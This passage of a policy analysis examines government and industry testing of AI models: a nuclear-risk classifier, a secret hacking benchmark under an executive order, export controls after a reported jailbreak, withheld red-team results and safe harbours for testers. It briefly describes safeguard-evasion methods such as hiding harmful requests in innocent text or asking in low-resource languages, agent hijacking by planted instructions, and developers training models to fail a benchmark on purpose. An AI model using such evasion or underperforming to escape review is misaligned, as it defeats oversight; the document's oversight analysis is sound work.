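The detection rate probably overstates how well the filter works, because NNSA's guidance shaped both the filter and the prompts that tested it. If the agency's list omitted some kind of dangerous conversation, the test prompts probably omitted it too, and the omission would not lower the score. Anthropic also refined the filter between rounds and did not state whether the final figures came from fresh prompts. CAISI avoided this problem in its hijacking tests by using one set of scenarios to choose attacks and another to measure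 them.

Anthropic also does not describe any attempt to disguise a worrying question to get past the filter. In 2025, government testers got past other Anthropic filters with methods such as scattering a harmful request among innocent text. The filter may catch a much smaller share of prompts disguised this way than of plainly written ones.

### False alarms and a catch in real use

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the filter as an experiment on part of Claude's traffic. It found real conversations "more complex and surprising" than the artificial ones but judged that the filter still performed well.

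The filter raised false alarms, as one would expect when the test included so few harmless prompts. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second tool that summarises many flagged conversations together, giving reviewers more context. This second step makes a sensitive filter much more practical, because a false alarm then uses some computing time instead of causing an innocent user to lose their account.

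Anthropic has weaker evidence that the filter catches real threats. In its one published example, the company's own red teamers set off the filter with deliberately worrying prompts, not knowing it was running. That makes this a fairer test than the artificial prompts, but the red teamers were not trying to hide their purpose from a nuclear filter, as a competent spy would. Anthropic has not reported how many conversations the filter flagged, how many of those were false alarms, or whether any came from someone who wanted a weapon.

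It did not disclose what share of the traffic the filter covered either, and that share could matter more than the detection rate. If the filter checked a random tenth of conversations, it would have about a 9.5% chance (0.1 × 0.948) of catching any given worrying one. Someone who held ten such conversations would have about a 63% chance of setting it off at least once, if its misses were independent. But someone who found a way of asking that the filter did not recognise could continue indefinitely without setting it off.

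### What outsiders have to take on trust

Nobody outside the partnership can check whether Claude was dangerous. NNSA may have found that the models could give real help to someone building a weapon, or that they provided nothing beyond what is in a good encyclopedia. Either finding would fit the public record, since an agency might reasonably build a filter before one is needed.

Anthropic has been far more open about biology. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63% on average and those with only basic internet resources scored 25%, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic had set 2.8 as the limit for acceptable risk, and it decided that the result was close enough to justify stronger safeguards. It keeps some biological thresholds and results secret, but it has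 published enough for critics to object to the small groups of eight to ten people or to the choice of 2.8. The card covers nuclear risk in one paragraph that contains no results.

Outsiders can't check the filter either, because they don't have the indicators or the prompts. The published scores come from the two organisations that built the filter, and both benefit from its success. When Anthropic first disclosed the testing in November 2024, it had just announced a partnership to supply Claude to American intelligence agencies. A record of careful work with the nuclear agency helps Anthropic win such customers.

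Wendin Smith, then an NNSA associate administrator, told Axios that the agency's knowledge was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation" and that such testing was a national security imperative. Anthropic said that it and the agency each had information they were obliged to protect, and that artificial prompts let them test the filter without exposing any of it. The company also promised to share what it learned with scientific laboratories and other developers.

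These are good reasons for secrecy, and it is hard to see who else could have judged the answers, but the test still needed an independent check. A second group of cleared experts who had not worked on the filter could write their own prompts, including disguised ones, and publish only the scores, which would reveal no more about weapons than the 94.8% figure does. Anthropic could also publish the filter's false-alarm rate in real use without involving classified information.

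### After the announcement

Anthropic hoped the partnership would serve as a blueprint. It offered the approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily adopt the tool. As of early December 2026, no other developer appears to have announced a nuclear filter built with NNSA. Some may have adopted one quietly, since a company has little reason to tell attackers which filters it runs.

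A developer with the indicators could probably train a similar classifier easily, but the developer would still need NNSA's staff to check the labels and would have to control the service that runs the model. The method therefore offers little protection for an open-weight model like GLM-5.2.

Anthropic has published less about nuclear risk since then. In the Opus 4 card, its threshold for dangerous capability covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for nuclear ones. The four categories of catastrophic risk in its *Risk Report* (2026) also omit nuclear weapons, and the contents page of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists chemical and biological tests but no nuclear section.

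The risk report's general criteria for prioritising threats include how likely the harm is, whether AI clearly adds to the danger from other technologies, and whether similar attacks have been common or damaging. Nuclear weapons could well rank low on these criteria, since no small group has ever built one and a chatbot can supply only information. It would be reassuring if the classified tests supported that judgement, but the public cannot know whether they did. The company also stresses that it still cares about risks outside the four categories, so the omission of nuclear weapons does not mean that it has switched the filter off.

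Three days after the new policy took effect, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The company had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. An NNSA spokesperson then said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

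The outcome of that review is not public. The order could have ended the expert help needed to keep the filter up to date, but it could not have disabled the filter itself, which runs on Anthropic's side. Other classified work with the company continued. In June, an official told Finley (2026) that intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to test its Mythos model on secure government systems (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Whether NNSA still tests new Claude models for nuclear risk is unknown.

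## The classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 ordered a secret test of how well language models can hack. A model that passes the test's threshold becomes a candidate for up to 30 days of government review before its developer gives it to anyone else. The US government has published no results from the test. The nuclear agency and Anthropic also kept the questions in their earlier test secret, but they published how often their filter was right.

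### What the order requires

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), takes up three pages in the Federal Register, and one section covers testing. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting other officials, including the president's science adviser. On the usual reading, the director decides both where the threshold lies and which models reach it. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its own model's score.

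The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model still in development would be covered, and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to get the model early. Under the order, the 30-day period comes before the release to these partners, though press accounts often describe it as a wait before public release. If the partners then had the model to themselves for another 30 days, the public would get it 60 days after the government did.

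Nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to that section, so it does not stop officials from restricting a model under another law, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

NIST has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI, which already had voluntary testing agreements with the main developers.

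### Skill at attack, not resistance to it

The benchmark is a capability evaluation that measures what a model could do to other people's computers. The order doesn't require anyone to measure how well the model itself withstands an attack. A covered model might obey all, some or none of the instructions planted in the ministry's mail. Reviewers could test for this during the 30 days, but the order doesn't guarantee that buyers would see the results.

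The difference matters in practice because the order also tells agencies to help defenders, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, use covered models. A hospital would use such a model to search its own systems for flaws. The model would read code, logs and error reports, some of which outsiders can write. If a planted instruction hijacked it, the attacker would control a model skilled at hacking that was already inside the hospital's network. The hospital therefore needs the model tested for resistance to hijacking at least as much as for skill at finding flaws.

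The benchmark also may not distinguish a model from the safeguards around it. In June 2026 Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5, for selected users, and Claude Fable 5, a closely related public version with safeguards against hacking. If testers switch the safeguards off, as CAISI did when it measured the full ability of American models, the two would presumably get similar scores, even though the public would get far less help with hacking from Fable 5.

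### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in a letter that it would need an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The requirement also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

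The government did not publish the letter, and officials' explanations differed. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which draws on a copy of the letter, reports Lutnick's concern that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5 but had given it only verbal evidence. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release.

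These explanations could all be true, since a foreign spy could use a jailbreak that a company had been slow to fix. But each needs different evidence. The jailbreak claim requires a test of the safeguards, and the fear of foreign spies requires reason to think they could get access and would gain from it. The charge of recklessness depends on what the two sides told each other. The government has made none of this evidence public.

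Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow. It presented the search for flaws as ordinary repair work, and in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, it exposed a few minor, already known flaws. Other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic also reported that its staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The company had an interest in playing the problem down, but more than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. If so, the official testers either missed the jailbreak or did not consider it serious.

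On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick for the "technical evaluations and red team reports" behind the decision and the names of those who prepared them (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had measured every developer's models against the same standard. Duncan (2026) reported in the *Washington Post* that, as of that day, the government had still given no official explanation.

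Lutnick relaxed the restriction on 26 June for Mythos 5 only, so that Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations could use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which refers to an evaluation of "diversion risks" without describing it. A few days later he withdrew the controls on both models. He publicly attributed this decision to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, as reported in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

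The word "now" suggests that something had changed, and Anthropic had added a classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the classifier blocks the technique behind the dispute in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. That percentage covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

Congress learned a little more in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, testified at a House hearing. S&P Global (2026) reports that members asked about a news report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department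 that assesses models.

CAISI does not appear to have published a result for either model. The closest available evidence is Anthropic's statement that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with Kessler's account, because if CAISI thought highly of the old safeguards, it is unclear which evaluation justified the restriction. However, CAISI may have reached that view only after 12 June, or officials may have decided that even very strong safeguards were not enough for a model this good at hacking.

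The legal basis is also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and one covering goods that foreign military intelligence might obtain. But the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and most people use Claude remotely. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the restriction.

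Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department regularly uses private letters of this kind to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one so broadly.

The episode makes the executive order's framework look less voluntary. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

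### A finished framework that stayed private

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been ready by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that the threshold is classified, like the benchmark. The order does not classify the framework, and many people expected to read it. The official said that some things may be unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

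White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. Three people familiar with the discussions then told Axios that the administration did not intend to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). Uninvited companies did not learn what it contained. Neither the British government nor the European Union would comment on whether foreign governments could become trusted partners.

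Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people who spoke to reporters. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but that officials had not clearly defined either condition. They reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible. Officials from several agencies would review each model in a high-security environment and log all access to it. Employees "would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's staff, in which case a company might have to stop using its best model internally for a month. The phrase could also refer to government employees, and outsiders can't tell which reading is correct without seeing the document.

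Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open-weight models are exempt. A Chinese developer would be unlikely to hand the NSA an unreleased model anyway, and CAISI can download models such as GLM-5.2 once they are public. The exemption is harder to defend on security grounds for American open-weight models. A developer cannot recall parameters that people have already downloaded, so a test could prevent misuse only if it took place before release.

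### The NSA as examiner and user

Later in August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models". According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, he did not say which companies were taking part in the new programme or whether any had handed over an unreleased model. "Access" could mean testing a model, using one through a company's service, or running a copy on the agency's own network.

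The NSA has reasons to want all of these. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs the security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Defense One also relays a *New York Times* report that the NSA was already trying out a version of Mythos, testing the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

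The agency that decides which models are dangerously good at hacking therefore also wants to use the best ones for its own operations. This overlap has some benefits, because people who attack networks for a living can probably write a more realistic test than anyone else. But a low threshold would give the government early access to more models, a month before any bank or utility could use them to repair its systems. The order calls for rules on how the government may use a model during the review. Those rules are presumably in the unpublished framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA may use a model for its own operations while testing it.

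### The suit over the records

Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to see federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September. The defendants are the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In its complaint, Protect Democracy called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

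The first records arrived within two weeks. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages from the science office in which officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. Readers could learn little more than that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

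In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share information on software flaws. The two sides also reached an agreement that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. But on 30 October the government replied that it would withhold everything it had found, 30 records totaling 60 pages.

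The White House did have to list the records it withheld. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a summary of the reply on the little-known news site Bot Mutiny, describes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, and a seven-page draft executive order from May. The remaining 28 records are nearly all emails to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that name trusted partners cleared for early access to "a covered model".

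The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. This is hard to reconcile with the August remark about "unclassified" things, and with a meeting at which officials went through the framework with a roomful of company staff. Officials may have classified the document later, or classified only parts of it. By law they should then release any other parts that make sense on their own, but they say there are none. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by early November.

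The emails are some of the best public evidence that the programme has begun, because officials would not clear partners for a covered model unless they regarded some model as covered. They are not conclusive, because the earliest predate the framework by more than a month, and some may refer only to the Claude models under export controls, which Lutnick's letter of 26 June called "Covered Models".

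| Part of the process | What the public can learn |
|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | That they concern hacking |
| Threshold | Nothing |
| Models designated | No names |
| Scores | None |
| Framework | Title, date, length and press accounts |
| Trusted partners | That officials sent 28 messages naming some |

Even if Protect Democracy wins its lawsuit outright, the test might not be revealed, because the NSA is not a defendant and the narrowed request does not cover the benchmark or the threshold.

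### What secrecy protects

There is a good case for keeping the tasks secret. Published questions can end up in training data, as with any benchmark, but this one also gives developers an unusual reason to want a low score, because a high score brings a month of review and perhaps restrictions on sales. A developer who knew the tasks could train a model to fail them while leaving its other hacking skills intact, and one who knew the threshold could aim just below it.

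A realistic test may also contain material that would help attackers, such as unrepaired flaws or techniques the NSA itself uses. A foreign intelligence service could use even a list of scores to identify the model most worth stealing. The Congressional Research Service points out that collecting so much sensitive information about models in government systems makes those systems a target too.

These arguments are much weaker for keeping the rest of the process secret. Officials could publish the number of tasks, whether testers switch safeguards off, how they allow for chance, and how a developer can appeal, without revealing any of the tasks. From what is publicly known, the framework deals mainly with procedure. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, and Forlini quotes him as calling the decision not to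 publish "baffling".

### Errors, appeals and smaller developers

Chance can decide whether a model near the threshold is covered. Suppose a benchmark has 40 tasks and a model must solve 20 to be covered. A model with an independent 45% chance of solving each task would solve 18 on average, but it would have about a 32% chance of reaching 20. With 400 tasks and a threshold of 200, its chance of reaching the threshold would be only about 2.5%. Nobody outside the programme knows which case is closer to the NSA's test.

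A faulty set-up can cause far larger errors. In the Japanese tests of GLM-5.3, the model's score rose from 3.8% to 52.1% with corrected settings. If the threshold had been 50%, the model would have avoided designation on the first run but not on the second. Outsiders could have noticed that the first score was implausibly low for the successor to GLM-5.2, but when a score is secret, only the testers can notice such an error.

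A developer who suspects such an error has few ways to confirm or challenge it. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, argues in Breaking Defense (2026) that "being labeled" is not voluntary, since the NSA applies a benchmark that companies can neither see nor contest. Companies can refuse only the next step, handing over the model, and Kessler's remarks suggest that refusing could hurt them.

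Large companies can cope better with the uncertainty. Three of them commented on the draft, and they have staff who talk to officials regularly. A small developer may not know whether its next model will be covered, or how to plan a launch around a month's delay. The order lets any developer ask in advance whether a model is covered, but if officials want to see only models that are nearly ready for launch, the answer will come too late to change much. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition from left and right that wants the framework published, and notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

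The exemption for open-weight models removes one burden from their makers, but some makers told Nolan they worry that customers might come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Those customers would be misreading the test, because coverage indicates that a model is skilled at hacking, not that it is safe or reliable.

### Outside assessors and proposals in Congress

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, an October 2026 proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, focuses on the NSA director's power to both set the standard and decide which models meet it, without any outside check. Under the proposal, the defence department would appoint federally funded research centres as assessors, with candidates such as MITRE, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure facilities and experience with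 the agencies involved, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government officials with clearances would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does.

This would deal with errors fairly well, because a second team could find a broken set-up or a badly placed threshold without making the tasks public. However, the assessors would be less independent of the government than of the developers, because they work under contract to the defence department, which includes the NSA, and may be reluctant to embarrass it. The extra step would also use up some of the 30 days. The federation considers this delay manageable, and assessors could shorten it by checking the benchmark before any model arrives. Buyers would learn nothing new about particular models, since the results would stay secret.

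Some members of Congress want to move the work elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would put oversight of the most advanced models in a civilian-led federal framework. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan told Nolan that the subject belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". But a civilian agency might not be more open. In June, a senator asked about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)).

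In July, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) posted a bill with a section on testing frontier models before public release. The bill's definitions cover weaknesses that a third party could exploit in an AI system, including poisoned training data, theft of the model and attacks that get around its safeguards. A test built on those definitions would measure how well a model resists attack, which the ministry needs to know before it connects a model to its mail.

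## Test results that were withheld

Executive Order 14409 made the government's hacking benchmark secret from the start. American officials have also held back test results that do not seem to have been classified. The defence department has not released the details of its medical pilot. A finished NIST report on an exercise from October 2024 never came out, and in June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI, which is part of NIST, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

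### An exercise in Arlington

In September and October 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that also ran the medical pilot, held an online contest for adults in the United States. Kennedy and colleagues describe its three rather mild scenarios. The 457 people who enrolled had to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser to make factual errors, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers. The organisers chose the red team for a second exercise from the top 30 scorers.

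The second exercise took place in late October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. Four organisations had applied to have their products attacked. Two teams tried to make the products misbehave in ways covered by six categories of risk. They also judged how useful the categories were, because the exercise was partly a test of NIST AI 600-1, the agency's guide to the risks of generative AI.

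The public knows the results only through the press. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises an August 2025 article in WIRED, reports that about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of Meta's Llama model, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's avatar generator and a security system from Robust Intelligence. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave advice on cyberattacks. Some categories in NIST's guide were reportedly too vague to use.

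The 139 methods average about six for each combination of the four products and six categories. Like the 800 findings of the medical pilot, the total of 139 does not show how serious the flaws were or how often each method worked. The criticism of NIST's guide would not have helped an attacker, and it may have been the most widely useful result because many organisations plan their own tests around the guide.

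Company representatives attended, so the makers of the four products probably learned about most of the flaws. Their customers and other companies with similar products did not.

### Why the report did not appear

In a blog post, *unofficial publication*, one participant has confirmed that the red team wrote a report on the vulnerabilities and that it was never published. The participant dates this to January 2025, the month President Trump took office, and invites readers to "draw your own conclusions".

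The motive is much less certain. According to The Decoder, several people told WIRED that officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. If they are right, officials may have guessed what the new administration would dislike and acted without an order from it. An anonymous participant suspected that the reason was hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

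The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 partly fits the political explanation. It called for NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework, and the Arlington teams had tested whether systems would spread disinformation. But the plan also called for more red teaming of this kind. A former NIST employee told WIRED that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden, so the change of president probably doesn't fully explain why the results were withheld.

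The caution continued after the transition. In their October 2025 paper, Kennedy and colleagues name NIST as the sponsor of the online contest but attribute the Arlington exercise to "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", and they do not give the number of flaws. They are more open about a third exercise, on bias in nine countries and languages. They name its sponsor, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and one of the agency's staff is a co-author.

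### CAISI's pause and return

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the executive order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration put the order into effect. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the account, which came from unnamed sources. The pause came amid concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

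Carrying out an order is a reason for agencies to coordinate, but it does not explain what harm CAISI's reports would have done. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so the pause may partly reflect a dispute over who was in charge.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek lets businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. His letter does not independently confirm the pause, because its only source for the pause is the *Journal*'s article. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which drew on two people familiar with CAISI's role, also reported that the administration had stopped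 it from publishing.

CAISI published no model assessment between 1 May and 17 July, about 11 weeks, but it seems to have gone longer without one the previous winter, so this gap is not much evidence either.

CAISI did all its work on GLM-5.2 during the reported pause, then published a 21-page report on 17 July. No official appears to have explained publicly why CAISI could publish again. The table shows its main published assessments since 2024.

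| Published | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, with UK AISI | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic (US) |
| December 2024, with UK AISI | o1 | OpenAI (US) |
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | DeepSeek (China) |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI (China) |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) |
| July 2026, with UK AISI | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) |
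| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) |

As of early December 2026, all three models whose assessments NIST had listed since the pause were Chinese. NIST had also listed no assessments of American models for more than a year before the pause, so the pause alone cannot explain their absence.

These reports still include American models for comparison. In the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI found that the models best at hacking could exploit 20 of 41 known vulnerabilities on average to run code of their choice, while Kimi K3 never could. The testers had turned off the American models' filters, so the comparison doesn't show how well the safeguards on the public versions work.

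Favouritism is not the only possible explanation. The AI Action Plan directs CAISI to "publish evaluations of frontier models from the PRC", as CAISI noted in its first DeepSeek report. CAISI also relies on American companies for early access to their models, and the companies could withdraw it. UK AISI depends on the same companies, though, and still publishes results about their models. For example, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

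Publishing results for only one country's models can mislead readers even when every report is accurate. Suppose CAISI tests ten Chinese and ten American models and finds a serious flaw in four of each. If it publishes only the Chinese results, the public will know of four flawed Chinese models and no flawed American ones.

Developers could describe CAISI's findings themselves in their system cards, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in blog posts in 2025. But Transformer points out that the cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may still have found some, because the companies decide what to include and some findings may be classified.

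Some government buyers may learn more than the public. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, to help evaluate AI during procurement. A hospital or a foreign ministry would have to rely on what is published.

### What could still come out

Officials are legally required to keep classified information secret, but a whole report rarely needs to be classified. An agency can keep its questions secret and publish the scores, as Anthropic and the nuclear agency did with their filter. Classification is also unlikely to explain the missing Arlington report, because the organisers had recruited the red team through an open contest and company representatives were present.

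A detailed report could also help attackers. Testers can reduce this risk by publishing the kind of attack, the number of attempts, the success rate and the severity, but not the attack text. Gray Swan did much the same when it released its scenarios but few of the winning attacks. Some risk remains, because an attacker who reads only that Llama's safeguards fail in Gujarati still learns what to try. For a closed model, testers can delay publication until the developer has fixed the flaw. A delay helps much less with an open-weight model such as Llama, because old copies stay in use.

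Commercial confidentiality is a stronger reason to withhold results when testers have had privileged access. UK AISI has acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic gave it "non-public tooling and safeguard details". A company that saw those details in a government report might refuse to cooperate next time. An agreement could give the company, say, 30 days to remove trade secrets without letting it block the findings. Testers can also leave out the product's name, as UK AISI did in its jailbreak comparison, but then readers can't use the result to choose a product.

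Some tests lose their value once developers know the questions. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes a NIST service that will grade models on exclusive data. Secrecy of this kind does not require secret scores, or even that every question stay hidden. Suppose that a tester has 300 questions, publishes 60 chosen at random and keeps 240. A later model answers 90% of the published questions correctly but only 60% of the hidden ones. The standard error of the difference is

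√(0.9 × 0.1/60 + 0.6 × 0.4/240) = 0.05.

The gap of 30 percentage points is six times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model has probably seen the published questions. Outsiders can still use those 60 questions to judge whether the test is sensible.

Testers may also withhold results to protect themselves, since publishing a jailbreak can amount to admitting they broke the company's terms of service. A trusted intermediary could pass on the finding without naming the tester.

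Unlike the other reasons for withholding results, political embarrassment can't be addressed by removing details, because the embarrassing part is usually the main finding. The best remedy is probably a rule that officials adopt before they know the result, for instance that a summary will be published 90 days after testing ends unless someone gives a written reason for withholding it. Agencies could also keep a public register of tests, with the date, the kind of system and the reason for any secrecy. With such a register, the public would have known in early 2025 that an Arlington report existed, rather than learning of it from WIRED's article in August.

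CAISI already publishes some of its methods. In late 2026 it asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using a model. UK AISI has gone further by releasing its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, as CEPA notes. Outsiders can use published methods to run their own tests, but the methods contain no information about the models a government has already tested.

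### Reporting a flaw from outside

Government testers and Gray Swan's contestants have permission to attack a model, but an independent researcher who discovers how to hijack the ministry's agent may not have permission. In ordinary software security, researchers usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the maker privately, allow an agreed time for repairs and then publish.

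Testers of language models can get into trouble before they have anything to disclose. Terms of service commonly forbid customers to bypass safeguards, which is what a jailbreak test attempts, so the company may suspend the tester's account or threaten legal action. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed that developers promise good-faith testers a legal safe harbour, which would protect them from legal action, and a technical one, which would protect them from account suspension.

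*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out conditions for such protection. Testers would have to follow published rules, disclose flaws responsibly and avoid taking or misusing sensitive information. In a dispute, they would have to show that they had met these conditions. Companies could offer most of this protection without waiting for a law, by giving explicit permission on their websites and promising not to retaliate.

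The technical safe harbour is harder to provide than the legal one. A court can examine a tester's conduct months later, but a company has to decide at once whether to ban a user who is seeking help with a pathogen. A criminal could also claim to be a researcher. Account bans are one of the defences that make long jailbreak attempts difficult, so a developer has good reason not to waive them for everyone who asks. Registering testers in advance would help, but it would exclude people who come across a flaw by accident.

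Researchers with permission may still not know where to send a report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only three let people report anonymously, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Google defined four categories of prompt attack but accepted only three through its vulnerability programme. Many AI researchers did not know about the existing channels, and many jailbreaks were posted on social media instead.

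A flaw shared by many models takes the most work to report, because the person who finds it has to notify each developer separately. Such flaws may well be common, since the attacks that beat the most resistant model in Gray Swan's contest often worked on the others too.

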